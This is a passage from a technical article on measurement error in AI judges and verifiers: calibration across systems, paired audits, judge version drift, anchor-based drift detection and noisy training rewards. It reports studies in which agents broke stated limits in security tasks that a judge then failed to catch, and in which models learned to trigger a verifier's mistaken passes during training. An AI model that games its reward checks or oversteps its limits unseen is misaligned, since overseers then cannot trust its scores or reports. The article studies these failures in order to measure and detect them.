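The clearest reversal in Li's study comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's according to the reference check. GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher (95 per cent interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a team relying on its judgements would have confidently chosen the agent with the lower success rate.

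This judge was applying a different criterion from the reference check, which looks only at the final state of the database. The judge's instructions also required the agent to follow the company policy, which in this benchmark forbids using a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o followed it throughout more than half of its successful retail conversations. About a third of the judge's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations mentioned the rule, and none of those for GPT-4o did. If following the policy matters to the team, the judge may have been right to object. The team has to decide before calibrating whether a pass should require following the policy.

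Fiedler found that an AI judge reversed the ranking of two models on exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the deficit to 33.0 points. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

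A scorer's error rates can differ even between prompts given to the same model. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* studied whether pressure makes models invent facts about things that do not exist. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.916, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 per cent of acceptable responses, depending on the prompt. One kind of pressure appeared to increase invention by 9.3 points. When another AI model labelled the same responses, the increase was 2.3 points, which could be chance. The exact error rates are uncertain because the samples for each prompt were small and the reference labels came from AI models.

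### The assumption behind reusable calibration

These results seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, who state that their version of the Rogan-Gladen correction remains unbiased when the calibration outputs and the scored outputs come from different distributions. Their claim is correct if the chance of a pass depends only on whether the output is correct, and does so in the same way in both sets. A wrong output must therefore be equally likely to pass whichever system wrote it.

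Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that teams normally use the same judge with the same instructions on both sets. But error rates also depend on the outputs. The same judge can reject clumsy mistakes and accept subtle ones, so its false positive rate rises when a smaller share of a new system's mistakes are clumsy. Medicine has the same problem, and Li cites research going back to 1978 on how a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity vary between groups of patients.

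The simulation in the previous section could not reveal this problem because it varied only the base rate and held the judge's error rates fixed.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style may affect verdicts. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining the results. This works if the judge's error rates are the same for both systems within each group. The method would be hard to apply to the coding agents, because nobody knows which feature of the stronger agents' failures misleads the judges.

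Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference, with an interval, before sharing any calibration between them. A large difference is a good warning, but sharing can be unsafe even when the difference is small. Suppose the imaginary verifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 on the old system, and 1.0 and 0.4 on the new one. J is 0.6 on both, yet the new system's score is 10 points too high relative to the old one's. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and the false positive rate separately. Even then, a team with small calibration sets may miss a difference large enough to reverse a close comparison.

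### Labelling both systems' current outputs

The safest remedy is a paired audit, in which the team draws tasks at random, obtains a reference label for each version's output on each task, and averages the differences. Re-scoring a fixed set of old outputs can't replace this audit, because those outputs contain none of the new version's mistakes.

Testing both versions on the same tasks gives a more precise comparison from the same number of labels, because two versions usually succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Suppose each version is right about half the time and their results differ on a quarter of the tasks. With 100 labelled outputs from each version on unrelated tasks, the margin of error for the difference is about 14 percentage points. With the same 100 tasks for both, it is about 10.

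The judge's scores can still be used through tuned PPI, with the audited tasks as the random labelled sample. That sample includes both versions' current outputs, so it shows how the judge errs on each. A difference in error rates between the versions therefore doesn't bias the result. However, Li found that the intervals were somewhat too narrow with only 20 tasks, and suggests at least 40 as a rough minimum.

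The judge saves few labels, however. In simulated audits of 80 coding tasks, the interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide with labels alone and 14.2 with tuned PPI, about 5 per cent narrower. Ordinary PPI, which relies fully on the judge, widened it to 19.8 points. On AgentRewardBench, tuned PPI narrowed the interval by 13 per cent.

The judge helps so little because only tasks where the two versions get different results can show which is better. On other tasks the true difference is zero, so any difference between the judge's verdicts is noise. On AgentRewardBench, the judges were also less accurate on tasks where the agents' results differed (J of 0.55) than on tasks where they matched (J of 0.67).

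Close comparisons therefore need many labels. Li calculates how many for two versions whose results differ on 25 per cent of tasks and whose success rates differ by 5 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference within a pool of 300 tasks, a team would need to label both outputs for about 217 of them. A judge as informative as a typical one on AgentRewardBench reduces this to 202. To draw a conclusion about future tasks of the same kind, the team would need 778 tasks without the judge or 613 with it, more than many benchmarks contain.

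A team can't audit every change this thoroughly, and it may not need to when the difference is large. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared an AI judge's ranking of 25 customer-service agents with an automatic check of whether each task had been completed. When two agents' success rates were at least 10 points apart, the judge preferred the worse one less than 1 per cent of the time. When they were closer, it did so 31 per cent of the time (interval 12 to 50 per cent). Random error alone would make close pairs harder to rank, so this figure doesn't measure differential error. But averaging four judges gave the same 31 per cent, which suggests that the judges share many mistakes.

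Bodhwani and colleagues also found that their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, favoured Claude agents by about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to GPT-5.5's scores for the same agents. Li found only mixed evidence of such favouritism. Some judges were harsher on models from their own family, so a team can't assume that using a judge from another company removes the problem.

Li recommends using the judge to decide which comparisons deserve an audit. This is sensible for early screening, but a small measured change is not a reason to skip the audit. In this section's first table, a true loss of 5 points appears as a gain of 2.5. If a mistaken release would do serious damage, the team should audit the comparison whatever the judge's result.

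Even with fresh labels, the labellers' own error rates can differ between the systems. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, students accepted more wrong programs from the later version of a model. Labellers in a paired audit therefore need enough time and evidence to catch the new version's more convincing mistakes.

### A judge re-audited on the runs it scored

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference fresh labels can make, even when the judge stays the same. The study gave eight models security-testing tasks with stated limits, such as not changing any customer data. Each task hides a code that an agent can reach only by breaking the limits, so submitting the code proves a violation. An AI judge reads the remaining runs to see whether the agent broke the limits without submitting the code.

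The researchers first tested the judge on 100 runs labelled by five people. It caught all 74 violations but cleared only 17 of the 26 runs that had stayed within the limits, or 65 per cent. They then drew 100 new runs from the evaluation itself, 50 the judge had flagged and 50 it had cleared. One expert, who labelled them without seeing the judge's verdicts, confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the 50 cleared runs. Weighted to match the whole evaluation, these results mean the judge cleared about 90 per cent of the runs that stayed within the limits.

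Correcting with the old calibration's error rates gives an impossible violation rate of about −11 per cent for the 1,213 runs the judge read, whereas the new rates give about 20 per cent. The old rates imply that the judge wrongly flags 35 per cent of acceptable runs, so it should have flagged at least 35 per cent of all the runs, but it flagged only 331, or 27 per cent. The old calibration set may have contained more borderline cases, since eight of the nine runs that the judge wrongly flagged had also been flagged by at least one of the five annotators.

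Caldwell and colleagues report that the judge caught all 36 violations in the new audit. But all 36 came from runs it had flagged, and a miss could only have shown up among the 50 cleared runs. The audit found none there, so by the 3/n rule, up to about 6 per cent of cleared runs could contain missed violations, or roughly 50 of the 882 that the judge cleared. If 72 per cent of its 331 flags are correct, as in the audit, the judge found about 238 violations, so it could have missed about one in six.

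The audit provides even less evidence about differences between the models. Caldwell and colleagues correct all eight scores with the same pair of error rates, but the 50 cleared runs include only about six per model. Finding no misses in a model's six runs is compatible with a miss rate of almost 40 per cent. The largest differences between models would probably remain despite such an error, but the small ones might not. The judge and the automatic check together found no violation in 117 of GLM-5.2's 180 runs and 109 of GPT-5.4 mini's. If the judge missed nine more violations by GLM-5.2 than by GPT-5.4 mini, their order would reverse.

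## Changing the verifier: versions and drift

Teams replace their verifiers, and sometimes the company that hosts a verifier changes it without telling them. The same outputs then get different scores, so a chart of scores over time shows a rise or fall that no change in the system caused.

Suppose an upgrade raises the imaginary verifier's specificity from 0.7 to 0.9 and leaves its sensitivity at 0.9. For a system with 50 per cent good outputs, the pass rate falls from 60 per cent to 50. If the team keeps correcting with the old error rates, it will estimate the share of good outputs as (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.6, or 33 per cent, even though the true share is still 50 per cent.

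### What counts as a version

A verifier's version includes everything that can change its verdict on a given output.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Dated snapshot, or a fingerprint (hash) of the weights |
| Prompt and rubric | Full text, including any examples |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, length limit, reasoning budget, number of runs and how they are combined |
| Verdict extraction | Output format and the code that reads it |
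| Tools and evidence | Software versions, and which files, screenshots or test results the judge sees |
| Tests or reference answers | Version of the test suite or answer key |
| Pass threshold | The cut-off, and any rule for borderline scores |

Jarmak ties each verdict to the version of the output, the version of the verifier and the environment in which the check ran.

Minor settings can matter a lot. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), one judge had a small reasoning budget and a limit on response length. About 24 per cent of its responses contained no readable verdict, mostly because they ran past the limit. Forcing the judge to use a fixed format almost eliminated these failures.

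If a score changes but the system hasn't, the judge's verdicts may vary slightly from run to run, the team may have upgraded the judge, or somebody else may have changed it without telling the team. The team can measure the run-to-run variation by running one version twice on the same stored outputs, and the effect of an upgrade by running the old and new versions on those outputs. An unannounced change is harder to catch because the team doesn't know when to check for it.

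### Noise within one version

Ayyagari measured the noise in four judges on one cloud platform, with the temperature set to zero to minimise random variation. Ten language models each answered the prompts from three public benchmarks once, and each judge graded the same stored answers up to ten times.

The judges differed greatly in how often their verdicts changed between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts differed between two runs on 0.13 per cent of the comparisons in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's differed on 9.7 per cent of the comparisons in another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's differed on 4.9 per cent of the Arena-Hard comparisons between two runs, but 12.5 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once in ten runs. The study did not establish the cause, though earlier work points to rounding differences when servers process many requests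 together.

Most of this noise cancelled out in the averages. No model switched between beating and losing to the benchmark's reference model. Gemini's top three were the same in every run, but Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

The study also compared Sonnet 4.5 with its successor, Sonnet 4.6. Their rankings on Arena-Hard put about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Two runs of the same Sonnet version typically disagreed about two pairs, although the least stable judge's worst case was about seven. The upgrade therefore changed the ranking more than a typical rerun did, but a team that ran each version only once could easily confuse the upgrade's effect with variation between runs. On MT-Bench, the average score for the same answers fell from 8.33 to 7.64 out of ten.

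Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and publishing an interval for the rate at which its verdicts change. Repeated runs help only with the judge's own noise. In Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, six of the nine neighbouring positions were too close to separate statistically. A perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number unresolved, because 500 prompts are too few.

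### Origin, direction and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, asked what changes when a team replaces a judge with the next model in the same family. They had the old and new versions of three open-weight judges score 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. Because the weights were open, they could fix each version exactly.

They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

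score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on each criterion, such as soundness or novelty, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is an offset, and g turns the total into a mark. A new version of the judge can change any of these.

- If b changes, the scale's *origin* moves. Every proposal becomes easier or harder to pass, but their order stays the same. Converting the scores or moving the pass mark can repair this.
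- If w changes, the *direction* of the scale moves. Suppose one proposal has 4 for soundness and 2 for novelty, and another has 2 and 5. A judge that weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3 prefers the first, 3.4 to 2.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 it prefers the second, 3.8 to 2.8. No conversion of the old totals can recover the new order, so the team has to rescore the proposals.
- If g flattens, the scale loses *resolution*, and good and bad proposals get nearly the same mark. Conversion is useless because the difference is no longer in the scores. The team should not use the new version, at least with that prompt.

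The results below exclude 48 proposals reserved as a test set. Shifts in the average are in standard deviations. The fourth column shows how much the turnover in the top group exceeded the turnover when one version scored the proposals twice.

| Change of judge | Shift in average | Top 30% replaced | Excess over rerun | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points | 18% |
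| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points | 86% |

After the Mistral upgrade, the scores barely distinguished between proposals. The new version gave 93 per cent of the 300 proposals the same score. Only about 21 received a different one, so ties must have filled most of the 90 places in the top group. Most of the 59 per cent turnover was not due to the upgrade, since the old Mistral judge was already inconsistent from one run to the next.

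Gemma had the largest real change in ranking, although its average shifted only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. A team that checked only the average would have concluded that little had changed.

The new Mistral judge could still assess the proposals. It wrote a specific explanation for each one and, when asked only to list defects, found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, whereas the old version had found fewer. It failed to turn that assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread of scores, and the same upgrade did not collapse the spread on a set of code reviews. Teams therefore have to test a new model with their own prompt and their own kind of output.

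Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before any upgrade. The team scores a small set of items of known quality with both versions and asks three questions in order:

1. Do more than half the items get the same score, or does the new judge barely separate good items from flawed ones? If so, don't deploy it.
2. Do the two versions' rankings differ more than repeated runs of either version? If so, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
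3. Do more than 10 per cent of the items cross the pass mark? If so, convert the scores.

They settled these thresholds after seeing most of their data, then tried them on two new pairs of judges. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the test correctly indicated that conversion was needed but underestimated the problem. Only 12.5 per cent of the 48 test items crossed the pass mark, compared with 33 per cent of the full set, which conversion reduced to 19 per cent. For Gemma, the test overestimated the shift, which was nearly three times as large on the test items as on the full set. A small test set seems good enough to identify the kind of change, but not its size.

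### Detecting a silent change

An anchor set is a fixed set of labelled outputs that the team rescores to see whether the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixes anchors into live scoring, so that when scores fall a team can tell whether the system or the judge is responsible. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring begins, the team sets aside outputs with human labels and has the judge score them. For each one it calculates gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2, with both scores between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.5 means agreement, and a higher gap means that the judge was more generous than the human. The average gap is the baseline.
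2. After every few live items, the software picks an anchor at random and has the current judge score it again.
3. Two running totals start at 1. After each anchor, the software multiplies one by 1 + λ × (gap − baseline), so it tends to grow if the judge has become more lenient. It multiplies the other by 1 + λ × (baseline − gap), which tends to grow if the judge has become harsher. The stake λ depends only on earlier anchors and is small enough that a total can never become negative.
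4. The alarm sounds when either total reaches 2/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever having a false alarm. With R separate criteria there are 2R totals, and the threshold is 2R/α.
5. A second monitor watches the live scores for a fall in quality. If it sounds, the team waits for a set number of further items, the guard window. An anchor alarm before the end of that window means that the judge has changed. If the anchors stay quiet, the team blames the system.

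Suppose half the anchors are good and the imaginary verifier wrongly rejects 5 per cent of all the anchors (gap 0), wrongly passes 15 per cent (gap 1) and is right on the other 80 per cent (gap 0.5). The baseline is then 0.55. With a stake of 1, the lenient total is multiplied by 0.45 after a wrong rejection, 1.45 after a wrong pass and 0.95 after a correct verdict. The average multiplier is 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 1.45 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 1.

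So while the judge is unchanged, each total is a fair bet, whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. With two totals and a threshold of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts and however often anyone checks it.

Suppose a silent change raises the verifier's false positive rate from 0.3 to 0.5. Wrong passes rise to 25 per cent of the anchors, and the average multiplier becomes 1.05. Because the losses compound too, typical growth is only about 1.7 per cent per anchor, so the total takes roughly 175 anchors to reach 20. At one anchor for every five live items, that is nearly 900 live items.

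Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 human-rated items, either chatbot responses or summaries, and changed the judge after item 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors and a check every five items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot responses and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of the 60 streams of each type.

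The monitor never attributed this change to the system, partly because the second monitor is designed to react only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher scores. A stricter prompt, which lowered most scores, was a harder test. On chatbot responses with a guard window of 300 items, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams. With a window of 50, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29. The system had also got worse in half of the 120 streams, and the method counts "judge" as the right answer there too, so a team still has to check the system after an anchor alarm.

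A common alternative is to run an ordinary significance test on recent anchors each time a new score arrives. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as tests are repeated. In Li's experiment, this approach raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3 per cent for the betting method.

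The guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. The experiments reused stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave exactly the same scores. A live judge is noisier, and if a single noisy pass sets the baseline slightly wrong, one of the totals can grow even though the judge has not changed. A team should score its anchors several times at the start.

### What anchors miss

The monitor tests whether the average gap has changed, so it can miss opposite errors that cancel out. Suppose the imaginary verifier's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while its false positive rate rises from 0.3 to 0.4. It still passes 60 per cent of the anchors, and the average gap is still 0.55, but J has dropped from 0.6 to 0.4. Keeping separate totals for good and bad anchors would reveal this change, though the threshold would have to be higher to allow for the extra totals.

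A more serious blind spot is that the anchors are old outputs. If the anchor results are stable, the judge is probably treating those outputs as it did before, but this doesn't show that its original judgements were right, because the baseline includes any errors in them. Old outputs also don't contain a new system's mistakes, as the previous section noted. If those mistakes are more convincing, the new system's score rises while the anchor results stay the same, and neither monitor raises an alert.

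Changing the anchors to match the new system would solve this problem but make it impossible to detect drift in the verifier. Teams therefore need both a frozen set to detect changes in the verifier and regular samples of current outputs with new human labels to measure its present error rates. If the human standard changes, they have to relabel the anchors and calculate a new baseline.

Keeping the anchors private also helps, because a judge that has seen an anchor during training may score it differently from a new output of the same quality. When Zhang and Yang tested whether the judges recognised the proposals, the new Qwen version could identify 29 per cent by title and the old one 12 per cent.

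### Upgrading on purpose

Before upgrading, a team can run both versions on the same stored outputs. Suppose it does this with 1,000 outputs. The old version is the imaginary verifier, and the new one has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. The last two columns show the truth, which the team doesn't yet know.

| | Outputs | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 470 | 430 | 40 |
| Only the old version passes | 130 | 20 | 110 |
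| Only the new version passes | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Both versions reject | 370 | 30 | 340 |

People should first label the 160 outputs on which the versions disagree, without seeing either verdict. The new version is right on 130 of these and the old one on 30, so the new version is right on 100 more of the 1,000 outputs, a difference of 10 percentage points in accuracy. Labelling the other 840 outputs can't change that difference, because the two versions give the same verdict on each and are therefore both right or both wrong.

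However, the disagreements alone don't give the new version's error rates. Measured on those 160 outputs, its sensitivity would be 20 out of 40, or 0.5, when it is really 0.9. The team therefore also labels a random fifth of the agreements, 94 joint passes and 74 joint rejections. It should find about eight bad outputs among the passes and six good ones among the rejections. Multiplying by five gives roughly 40 and 30 shared mistakes, so the team can fill in the whole table with 328 labels instead of 1,000.

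If the new version is better, the team's best option is to rescore all the earlier outputs with it, which is possible only if someone kept them. For agents, that means keeping the full record of each run and whatever evidence the judge saw. If rescoring is impossible or too expensive, the team should end the old series of scores, start a new one under a new version number, and publish scores from both versions for a few systems so that readers can see how much the change shifted the scores.

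Converting the old scores with a formula takes less work, but it works only for averages, and not always for those. For Qwen, a conversion based on 40 or more proposals typically removed more than three quarters of the shift in the average. For Gemma, most conversions based on 80 proposals removed less than two thirds of it. Even a straight-line conversion fitted to the full set explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved.

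A team should also decide in advance which events require new labels and new error rates. Sensible triggers are:

- a change to any part of the version record
- an anchor alarm
- a new system, or a new type of task or user
- a revised human standard
- a date on the calendar, in case nothing else prompts a check.

### Benchmarks that changed their graders

*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes a change of grader on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the AI company Hugging Face. The leaderboard's mathematics test has 1,324 hard problems. The original checker was designed for answers given in one exact sentence, and it misread many sets, intervals and matrices. In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the checker and regraded all 3,751 models ever submitted.

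The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores because they usually put the answer in a box, which the old checker could not parse. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four there stayed the same. Regrading was the right choice because adding 4.66 points to every old score would have left most of the unfairness in place.

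Hugging Face lists many correct answers that the old checker rejected, but it does not report how many wrong answers the new one accepts. The higher scores therefore show that the new checker is more lenient, but not exactly how much more accurate it is. Hugging Face could have measured this by labelling a sample of the changed verdicts.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how to match a repair to the fault. In January 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains it, found faults in two of the most difficult problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers. The other was in the wording of the problem, which regrading could not fix, so Epoch AI reran that problem for every model that had scored above 10 per cent. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records both repairs under a new version number. Epoch AI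 also gives new version numbers to changes as small as a software update.

A much larger correction followed. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a warning that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow a human review. The new version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the maintainers corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that model rankings stayed similar but scores rose across the board. A reader who compared one model's old score with another model's new score would have seen a gain that came partly from the corrections. Epoch AI kept the old results on a separate page, which makes that mistake less likely.

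Changes are harder to interpret when several happen at once. In July 2026, Senior SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, replaced its single AI judge with a panel of two. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that the panel was more consistent when regrading the same repair and lowered scores by around 4 per cent on average. The same update increased the number of attempts per model to three and changed which tasks counted, so the difference between a model's old and new published scores combines the effects of all these changes. Because nobody can separate those effects, the maintainers are right to recommend using only the new leaderboard, and they have archived the old one.

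### Keeping the old judge or adopting a better one

Keeping an old judge preserves an unbroken series of scores, which is a good reason to keep it in the middle of a comparison. A team choosing between two versions of its product should finish with the judge it started with, or score both versions again with the new one.

The case for keeping a judge fixed is weaker over longer periods. The judge's error rates can change as the systems it scores improve, so its earlier and later scores may not be comparable. A known fault can also do harm even if it stays constant, as the DeepSeek models' scores show. And unless a team holds the judge's weights itself, the provider can withdraw the judge. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study.

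Newer judges are not always more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax's judges on four datasets. The only robust gain from one judge to the next came between the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the 4-billion one. No step between neighbouring MiniMax releases brought a robust gain. A new judge can also be either stricter or more lenient than the old one, although many teams planning an upgrade assume it will be stricter. The new Qwen version was more lenient than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4.

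A team should therefore adopt a new judge when human labels on the team's own outputs show that the new judge makes fewer of the errors that matter. If the labels show no clear gain, the team should keep the old judge for as long as it is available, because every switch requires new labels and rescoring. If they do show a gain, the team should switch between projects, rescore what it can, and keep running the old judge on the anchors and a sample of new outputs until it has enough results from both judges to measure the break.

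## Errors in a verifier used as a training reward

Training a model on a verifier's verdicts can change the verifier's error rates, even if the verifier itself stays the same. Training makes accepted outputs more common, including those the verifier accepts by mistake, so the verifier soon receives a different mix of outputs from the one the team calibrated it on. The damage depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts.

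### From verdicts to updates

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual method for training on pass/fail verdicts, compares several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. How strongly it pushes each answer depends on the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If five of eight answers pass, each pass has an advantage of +0.77 and each fail −1.29. If all eight get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

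Suppose the imaginary verifier supplies the rewards and its errors are random, so every wrong answer is equally likely to pass. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap of 0.6 is the verifier's Youden index, J. GRPO divides this gap by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so a right answer's advantage is on average J / σ higher than a wrong one's.

### What random errors do

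*Rate or Fate?* uses this difference to predict how p, the model's share of wrong answers to a question, changes during training. In its simplest form, the equation is:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the size of the updates. Every term except J is positive, so wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive and eventually replace right ones if J is negative. If J is zero, the model doesn't improve. Among verifiers with a positive J, a worse one only slows learning. By this equation, a model trained with the imaginary verifier learns 61 per cent as fast as with a perfect one when half its answers are right, and 49 per cent as fast when 90 per cent are.

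The prediction assumes that the errors are random, the updates are small, and each group of answers is freshly sampled from the current model. It also assumes that the model already gets the question right occasionally, because training can only amplify answers that the model produces. Finally, it assumes that training has no KL penalty, a common addition that keeps the model close to its starting point. With a KL penalty, training settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so a noisy verifier does lower the final accuracy.

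The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. The model started at about 12.8 per cent accuracy on new problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
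| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a J so close to zero. One possible reason is that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the software cut off and scored as wrong, lowering J further.

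Training stopped after 1,410 steps with the scores still apart, so the table doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up. The theory implies that more steps, or more answers per question, should make up for the noise. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried more answers per question with two smaller Qwen models on school mathematics problems. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more answers, and each increase helped less than the last. Much longer training might still close the gap, but a team with a fixed budget should expect random errors to reduce accuracy somewhat.

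### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, rewarding each answer by the share of unit tests it passed, and measured the same share on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers together, with a set probability. Late in training, runs with no reversals scored 89.0 per cent, runs with 20 per cent of groups reversed scored 88.4, and runs with 30 per cent reversed scored 87.0.

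Reversing the results for a whole group is an unusually mild error. It reverses the update for that question, but the correct updates from other groups outweigh it as long as they are in the majority. Reversing the results of individual answers instead, at a rate of only 10 per cent, lowered the peak score by nearly 4 points.

A second experiment varied the two error rates separately. For each group, the software could turn every pass into a fail, turn every fail into a pass, do both or do neither. The table gives each run's peak score in per cent, so runs that later got worse look better than they ended up.

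| Passes turned into fails | 5% of fails turned into passes | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.2 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| 15% | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| 30% | 90.0 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.4 |
| 40% | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 84.3 | 78.1 |

The worst result, 78.1 per cent, came with both error rates at 0.5, where J is zero. A quarter of the groups keep their correct verdicts, a quarter have them reversed, and in the other half every answer gets the same verdict. On average, the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. The untrained model scored 48.7 per cent and clean training peaked at 90.0, so training with this verifier still produced about 70 per cent of the full improvement. That improvement is therefore not evidence that a verifier that is wrong half the time is useful.

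The improvement probably came from a penalty that the researchers left uncorrupted. A response without a block of code lost a quarter of a point whatever the verifier did, and early responses often ran out of space before reaching any code, so the model could improve a lot by learning to finish its answers. Using the peak score also makes the improvement look larger. In the main experiment, reversing half the groups gave an average peak of 59.9 per cent, but a late score of 35.5 per cent, below the untrained model, with huge variation between runs.

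If finishing answers accounts for most of the improvement, the verdicts account for only about 12 of the 41 points. A loss of 2 points looks more serious against those 12 points than against a score of 90. The experiment shows that training can work despite many random errors, but it doesn't establish an error rate below which a verifier is good enough.

The table also can't show which kind of error is worse. Plesner and colleagues first advised teams to favour precision, meaning few wrong answers among the passes. Their later analysis shows that swapping the two error rates leaves the learning signal essentially unchanged, because either error alone gives the whole group one verdict. Cells on opposite sides of the diagonal should therefore match apart from chance. They differ by up to 2.6 points, and each cell comes from a single random seed.

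The same paper includes a more realistic test, in which AI judges replaced the unit tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 87.1 per cent and stayed there. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 70.4 per cent and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but random errors would not produce this pattern.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

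Suppose that the 30 per cent of wrong answers the imaginary verifier accepts are exactly the ones that open with a certain phrase. Its error rates are unchanged and J is still 0.6. But a wrong answer with the phrase always receives a reward of 1.0, while a right answer receives 0.9 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every wrong answer has it, the false positive rate is 1 and J is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1.

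In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors like this in an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew the right answer. They trained two models for up to 500 steps with each error and tested them on 500 new problems. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
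|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No error | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
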